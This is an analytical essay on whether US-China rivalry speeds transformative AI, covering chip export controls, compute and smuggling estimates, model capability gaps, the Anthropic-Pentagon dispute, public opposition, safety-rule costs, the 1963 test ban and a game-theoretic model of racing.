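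A crash programme today would need enormous data centres, and these are hard to hide from satellites. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028, which is slow by American standards. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American builders planned to spend about 12 times as much in 2026 alone. China could be spreading a secret project over many smaller sites, but there is no sign of one.

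Most likely, some Chinese companies are racing towards AGI, while their government cares more about putting AI to use. That could change quickly if a security dilemma developed, with each country speeding up its AI work because it feared the other's.

### Chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

The United States treats China as a competitor at the frontier in its chip controls, whatever China's leaders want. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further and restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China.

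Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department banned those too when it tightened the rules in October 2023, so Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence.

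The Trump administration then loosened several controls. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license advanced chips worldwide, and in July it allowed H20 sales again. China responded by restricting H20 imports. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much better H200 to approved Chinese customers. It is unclear how many H200s have arrived since. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that if China imported three million, it would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

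The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power in data centres abroad, which they could generally rent until then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China. Compute counts as significant at 12 million points on the Commerce Department's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That is enough for many commercial uses but far too little to train a frontier model.

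The department also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so that a customer can't stay under the limit by renting a little from each. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, so it is not stricter in every respect.

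### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's import data show that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, puts China's share at about 15% and forecasts that it will stay there through 2027. The two estimates may differ partly because Epoch AI counts chips by location, and Chinese companies use some chips abroad.

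Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, or about a third of China's total. This figure combines two estimates. The first started with indictments and press investigations of chips that had gone missing on the way to other customers, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median was about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, and its median was about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

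The biggest unknown is how much smuggling the authorities and journalists miss. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is that they detect about a quarter of it. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

China's chip industry is growing fast from a low base. Chan reports that domestic chips made up 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held 90% or more before 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI compute, at least on paper, mainly because official Nvidia exports had paused.

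Huawei remains far behind Nvidia worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so the company's total output of compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its latest chip does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly. China makes little of it, and Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output of compute could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

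| Compute | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China, through 2025 | 660,000 |
| H20 chips that China imported legally, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |
| Remote-access limit in the November 2026 rule | about 760 |

These figures compare theoretical calculations per second. In practice, Nvidia's better software probably widens the gap, while Huawei narrows it a little by connecting hundreds of its chips into one system. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware is already good enough to train large models, and the main problem is that China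 doesn't have enough of it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The capability gap looks much smaller than the compute gap, though its size depends on how one measures it. In April, Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's had been lower. These figures evidently come from different measures, so one can't read them as a trend.

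Percentage scores also make the gap between Chinese and American models look small, because the best models now get similar scores on many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 and three American models on one mathematics competition, and all four scored between 93% and 96%. But on an unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

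CAISI combined its test results using a statistical method from school exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, so that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. Hard questions that few models can answer therefore give more information about the leading models than easy ones they all get right. On this scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

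CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's model is eight months behind is probably closer to the truth than the figure from DeepSeek's own tests, which is about two months. CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some were secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them.

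Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a stronger Chinese model, but it too did badly on difficult cybersecurity tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American governments. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times on average.

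The gap between Chinese and American models may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and points to export controls, immature Chinese hardware and a crackdown on distillation from American models.

### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that chip controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies do. These figures imply that American companies can buy about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies. Without the controls, they could still buy about four times as much. Lower spending therefore explains more of the gap than the controls do.

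Even so, a 60% difference matters. If Chinese compute doubled every year, it would take about eight months to make up the difference. The delay to Chinese AI could be shorter, because better methods can replace some of the missing chips, or longer, because some Chinese companies would surely have spent more if they had been free to buy the best chips. Chan agrees that the controls have slowed China in the near term.

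Chinese developers have found more efficient methods. Many of their models use only a small part of their network for each word they process, and DeepSeek and Moonshot redesigned how their models refer back to earlier text to use less memory and computation. Developers also store a model's parameters with fewer digits. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The German broadcaster DW reports that chip curbs led Chinese firms to focus on open models built with "good enough" technology.

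Chinese developers publish much of this work, so American companies can use it on far larger clusters. The controls may have sped up frontier AI development in this way, though American companies were looking for the same efficiency gains and would have found many of them anyway.

Chan also thinks the controls spurred China's chip industry by persuading its leaders that they could not rely on foreign suppliers. In Chan's view, controls that slow Chinese AI now may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, disagrees. It argues that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips whether or not American ones were available, and that Huawei cannot meet that demand because of limits on chipmaking machines.

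China's decision to restrict the H20 just after Washington allowed its sale supports IFP's position. But China had faced several rounds of controls by then, so its behaviour in 2025 is weak evidence of what it would have done without them. Both sides could be right about different periods. The early controls probably strengthened China's determination to make its own chips, and lifting them now would not undo that. Either way, a Chinese industry that produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia will do little to bring transformative AI forward this decade.

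### Effects on American companies

The controls might slow American companies by easing the competitive pressure from China. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances have intensified that pressure. The effect is probably small, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with one another.

The controls could also speed up American companies by leaving them more chips. As long as factories can't keep up with orders, chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell to China go to other buyers, usually American companies. If China bought three million H200s a year, that would equal about 13% of Nvidia's output of compute in 2026. The gain to American companies must be lower than 13%, since the H200 is an older design and making fewer of them does not free the same capacity for newer chips. The November 2026 rule works in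 the same direction, because a Malaysian data centre that loses a Chinese customer can offer the space to an American one.

The Cairo Review's essay says that the controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and will reduce their research budgets for years. The damage to research is hard to see so far, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's sales to grow from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. The essay also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there, but nobody knows how much the controls add to the risk of a war over Taiwan.

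Chip controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by some months but hardly changed when the first transformative AI will arrive. If anything, they may have brought it slightly closer.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

China is preparing export controls of its own. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

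The draft shows that Beijing regards some AI as too valuable to give away, which is evidence against the idea that it cares only about spreading the technology. But the draft does not show that Beijing wants superintelligence, and the ministry may partly want something to trade in talks with Washington.

The draft's effect on the pace of AI development depends on how officials treat open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Little will change if officials approve those licences quickly, but developers in both countries will lose time if each approval takes months.

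## Whether public opposition holds back AI or yields to the China argument

Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to rush AI development, and other people may object because rushing is dangerous. Employees can refuse to build military AI, voters can demand laws, and neighbours can fight a data centre. But their opposition delays transformative AI only if it stops the work. If another company takes the contract, or the data centre is built in the next county, the opponents may win their case without slowing development.

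### Google's staff and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to sort through military intelligence with machine learning, beginning with drone images and video. Google supplied some of the computer vision. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The letter later passed 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned.

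The protesters won most of what they asked for. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Palantir became the most important of them, and by May 2025 its contract for the Maven Smart System was worth up to almost $1.3 billion. Losing Google's researchers probably delayed the project, but it did not stop it.

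Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats this as part of a wider shift among AI companies towards presenting themselves as essential to national security. In April 2026 Google announced a contract for AI in classified military work. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements.

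Some staff objected again, with much less effect. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, stopped work the day after the announcement by combining sick leave with holiday, then resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned the same month. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying senior managers to reject the deal. They insisted that Google would not give in, but the company signed it.

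The contract contains some of the language that critics wanted. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), drawing on BBC interviews, reports that it allows "any lawful government purpose" but says that Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon does with its AI. If so, the clause depends on what oversight the Pentagon considers appropriate.

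Google had less to lose in 2018, when the first Maven contract was small and few other AI companies were competing for such work. By April 2026 its main competitors were willing to sign, and the Pentagon had just punished a company that refused.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That company was Anthropic, the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), summarising reporting by the New York Times, Anthropic's original 25 pages of restrictions shrank in negotiation to two conditions: no domestic surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights and that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. It said that, to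 its knowledge, neither condition had affected a single government mission.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

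The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable its software. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the episode. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had never thought a private company should take part in operational decisions.

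The Pentagon had trouble removing Claude on schedule. In mid-July, several of the largest defence contractors received written instructions to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later, ChinaTechNews reports, the Pentagon told the same contractors that they did not have to remove the products from Air Force systems immediately, though it might change its mind again depending on the lawsuits. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the Pentagon itself stopped using Claude around the start of October, roughly two months late.

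The Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, got an exception. It has kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software, on American military networks and on those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". Fear of China thus helped Anthropic.

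Courts have split over the administration's actions against Anthropic. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic puts the cost of that designation at billions of dollars in lost business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). The company has asked the appeals court to reconsider, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

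The appeals court's reasoning could discourage other companies from refusing the Pentagon's demands. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails when the government needs it. The majority held that motive is irrelevant and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not openly stated contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

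By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to Anthropic's competitors, and most of Maven's had moved months earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, and the missed deadline suggests there was some. But the dispute slowed military adoption by a few months at most, and Anthropic's frontier models kept improving faster regardless.

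### A proposed ban, the polls and the president

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar asked for much more when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would reach systems already in use.

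Congress has not passed the bill, and no developer has stopped work because of it. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would be easier to defend, but it would still restrict the research that companies expect to speed up their work most.

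Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI progress. In Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025), 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

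People are more divided on military AI. Ipsos's *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found that 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed such weapons, with 55% opposed in the United States and 53% in China. All these polls predate the war with Iran and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, either of which may have changed opinions.

The answers also depend on whether the question mentions a rival. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on Americans. Those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. Opposition was therefore less firm than a simple poll suggested, and it weakened in response to the same argument that officials now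 make about China.

President Trump's position has moved the other way, at least in words. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but Bloomberg also quoted him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

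Some officials had taken the risks seriously before Trump's tone changed. In August the administration was discussing with AI companies how to review new models for dangers such as biological weapons and threats to nuclear communications. The policy exempted open models, a category in which Chinese developers lead, and industry executives complained that it would put American companies at a disadvantage. Trump's change of tone may make such reviews easier to introduce, but it had not produced a binding limit on frontier development by early December. Opponents of any proposed limit can also cite his condition about China.

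### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have had more concrete success. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks them, counted $64 billion of American projects that opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of the projects were delayed rather than cancelled. The figures are also the full costs of projects that would take years to build, so they cannot be compared directly with a year of capital spending.

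Residents who oppose a data center usually want it to go away, or at least not to raise their electricity bills and use up their water. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. Tucson residents won a concession on water, but neither campaign prevented the computing power from being built somewhere.

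Enough local campaigns could still slow development, because each new site takes time and good sites are scarce. If compute doubles every year and local opposition leaves frontier developers with 10% less than they would otherwise have, they would be about 55 days behind. The 10% is a guess, but a 55-day delay would be longer than any the Google or Anthropic disputes caused.

Hardly any of this delay comes from military rivalry. People would object to noise and higher bills even if the United States and China were allies. The rivalry's larger effect is to give officials a reason to override local objections. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres and told agencies to offer federal land, in an order released with a national AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The rivalry speeds up AI here if it gets sites approved sooner than fear of electricity shortages or lobbying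 by companies would have.

### How the China argument answers demands for restraint

The China argument is that any restraint at home will give China the lead. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, follows the argument from 2017 to September 2023. Mark Zuckerberg used it against privacy rules in 2018. Sheryl Sandberg, then his deputy at Facebook, used it against breaking up technology companies in 2019, saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. In April 2023 Senator Mike Rounds and Palantir's Sankar used it against a pause in AI development.

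People who made the China argument often had a financial interest in it. In September 2021, 12 former security officials warned in a public letter that stricter antitrust law would help China. A week later, reporters revealed that all 12 had ties to large technology companies. Those ties do not make the warning false, but American companies still lead in AI, even though Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in 2017 that China would be better at it than the United States by 2025.

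AI Now Institute chose the entries in its timeline to show how the argument spread, so the timeline does not show how often the argument failed. It has failed several times. The Justice Department's antitrust case against Google went ahead, and a judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California then passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

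Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy that follows from the China argument, in which governments give up safety oversight in the hope of winning, expecting to fix any problems later. Senator Ted Cruz made the China argument in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The Chinese government's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence for every service, but the final rules dropped that requirement. Abiri takes this as a sign that competition shapes Chinese regulation too, while acknowledging that outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons from public statements. The final rules still require companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values", so an American official would be wrong to say that safety tests would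 leave American companies racing against unregulated Chinese ones.

According to Abiri, the policy works only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and the lead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and points out that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The eight-month lead that CAISI estimated is not long either. A short lead can also make officials more anxious to protect it.

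Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is only partly convincing, because environmental standards were meant to direct engineers towards cleaner cars and did so. Safety standards might similarly make AI safer without speeding up the development of more capable AI.

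The last assumption concerns safety more than speed. Abiri warns that deregulation would spread tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and could lead governments to deploy an AGI that nobody controls. Officials who accepted this would have a reason to support rules even if the rules did slow development somewhat.

### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) accepts that the United States should win and tries to estimate how much the safety laws then under discussion would shrink its lead. The laws would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

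The calculation starts with the budgets of two nonprofits that already do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, which Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. A company might have to spend $25 million to do the same. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%.

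Alexander gives the United States ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8. Since Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, it is possible to convert the loss into time. If each doubling of the compute ratio is worth the same amount of time, the results are as follows:

| Added cost of training | Remaining compute advantage | Lead lost |
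|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead far more than the safety rules would. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress projection that large sales of advanced chips would reduce the American advantage to about two times. On the same scale, a fall from ten times to two would erase 70% of the lead, about 80 times as much as the safety rules. Yet some officials who invoked China against safety rules, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, also wanted to loosen chip controls. Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 soon afterwards. If the administration had believed that every week of the lead mattered, it would have been more cautious about selling chips to China.

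The best reply to Alexander is that rules delay companies as well as costing them money. A company with a larger budget can pay for more testing, but it still has to wait months for an official to approve a model. The American lead also looks shorter than one to two years. The experts whom ChinaTechNews cites put it at six months or less, and Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models is four months. If a law made companies wait three months for a government review before training each new model, a single review would cut a four-month lead to one month, and several such laws could eliminate it.

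How much that reply matters depends on what the law delays. If it delays only the release of a finished model, the company can meanwhile use the model for its own research and start training the next one. Civilian adoption would then slow much more than frontier development. The laws that Alexander considered don't require companies to wait for approval. The reply is much stronger against the Sanders bill, which would stop advanced development. Alexander also concedes that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially could one day matter, particularly if China solves its chip shortage.

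Alexander also thinks the rules might help the United States. California's law makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and location tracking would make it harder to smuggle chips. Light rules now might also prevent an accident that would lead a frightened government to impose much stricter ones. Nobody has measured these benefits, but if the rules directly set the United States back only a few days, even small benefits could outweigh the delay.

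If the rules would delay transformative AI by only days, blocking them brings it only days closer. The China argument could speed up AI much more only if it prevents a pause or a strict licensing system that Congress would otherwise pass. Polls suggest that such measures could be popular, but AI companies would lobby against them even if China had no AI industry. The rivalry makes a long pause less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

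### The 1963 test ban

Public opposition to a military technology has forced the superpowers to change course before. On March 1, 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands, exploded with a force of 15 megatons, far more than its designers expected. Fallout sickened islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the next few years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such tests, in milk and children's teeth. Thousands of scientists petitioned to end testing, and parents marched against the tests.

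The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests, partly because the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on how to inspect suspicious tremors.

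The protesters wanted an end to testing but got only an end to American and Soviet tests in the open air. Fallout declined, but testing continued. The table's test numbers come from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing Tally*, and its rounded warhead numbers come from *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013).

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
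| Tests through 1962 | 300 | 221 |
| Tests in 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| Tests from 1964 until testing ended | 683 | 494 |
| Warheads, 1963 | 28,100 | 4,200 |
| Warheads, 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

More than two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty. The United States averaged about 17 tests a year through 1962 and almost 24 a year from 1964 until it stopped in 1992. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it reached about 31,300 warheads, and then shrank for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The Soviet stockpile grew almost tenfold. France and China did not sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

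President Kennedy had partly arranged for this outcome. To win over the military and the Senate, he promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. The treaty had some effect on the weapons themselves, because engineers could not safely test the largest bombs underground, but both countries were already turning to smaller warheads that fitted on missiles. Without the treaty, they might have tested even more.

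Public concern about nuclear testing faded once fallout declined. The historian Paul Boyer describes this change in American attitudes from 1963 to 1980 in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). Underground tests frightened people less than mushroom clouds and contaminated milk had, so later efforts to end all testing had weaker public support. By solving the health problem that had caused most of the alarm, the treaty probably made the arms race easier to continue.

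Opposition to AI could produce a similar bargain. If people object mainly to what they can see, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or a data centre that raises electricity bills, a government can restrict public releases and move data centres to remote federal land while research continues. Visible speed would fall much more than frontier speed. Some employees at leading companies already think the strongest internal models are too dangerous to release, so the public may never see some models.

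But fallout was a by-product that engineers could contain without giving up the bomb, whereas many of the harms people fear from AI, including mass unemployment, would come from using it. AI companies also depend on sales, while weapons laboratories could keep testing underground for decades on government money. A company that can't sell its best models loses the revenue that pays for the next ones, so a backlash that kept such models off the market for years would slow frontier development too, unless the government replaced that revenue.

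## Whether Washington and Beijing can agree to limit the race

The 1963 test ban restricted only the most visible part of the nuclear arms race. An agreement that slowed AI would have to restrict development itself, and each government would accept that only if it expected the other to comply.

### When restraint needs only trust

The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when two countries will race even though both would prefer not to. Each country chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between developing AGI at a normal pace and hurrying by doing less to reduce the risks. One of them is certain to get there first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a country that keeps to the normal pace has a chance *x*, below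 one half, of beating one that hurries. If either hurries, both lose *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse, war or an AI that nobody controls.

A country that hurries while its rival holds back raises its expected prize by *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If *G* is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each hurries whatever the other does. If *c* is larger, neither wants to be the first to hurry, but each will hurry if it expects the other to.

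Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so the numbers in the table below are invented. Setting *A* to 100, *B* to 20 and *x* to 0.25 makes *G* equal to 20.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one hurries | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both hurry | 50 each | 30 each |

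When the shared loss is 10, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 70 by hurrying and 60 by holding back too. When the loss is 30, hurrying gets it only 50, so neither country has a reason to hurry if each trusts the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents the second kind of problem, which they call a trust dilemma.

The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. A country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above *G*/*c*. This threshold is two-thirds when the cost is 30 and one-fifth when it is 100. When the cost is 10, the threshold is 2, so no amount of trust is enough.

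Governments could turn the dilemma into a trust problem by changing the payoffs. If they agreed to share the benefits of AGI, so that second place was worth 70 instead of 20, *G* would fall to 7.5. Restraint would then be possible even with a cost of 10, though each country would have to be at least 75% sure that the other would hold back. Reducing the advantage of hurrying would have a similar effect.

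Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same dangers. If Washington put the cost at 30 and Beijing at 10, Beijing would hurry whatever Washington did, and Washington, knowing this, would hurry too. Evidence of danger therefore helps an agreement most if it convinces both governments and each knows that the other is convinced.

The model may understate the appeal of restraint because it assumes that both countries suffer the full harm whenever either hurries, even if the careful country finishes first. If only an AGI built in a hurry were dangerous, a government that put the harm from runaway AI above 80 would hold back even against a rival that hurried, and would not need an agreement to restrain it.

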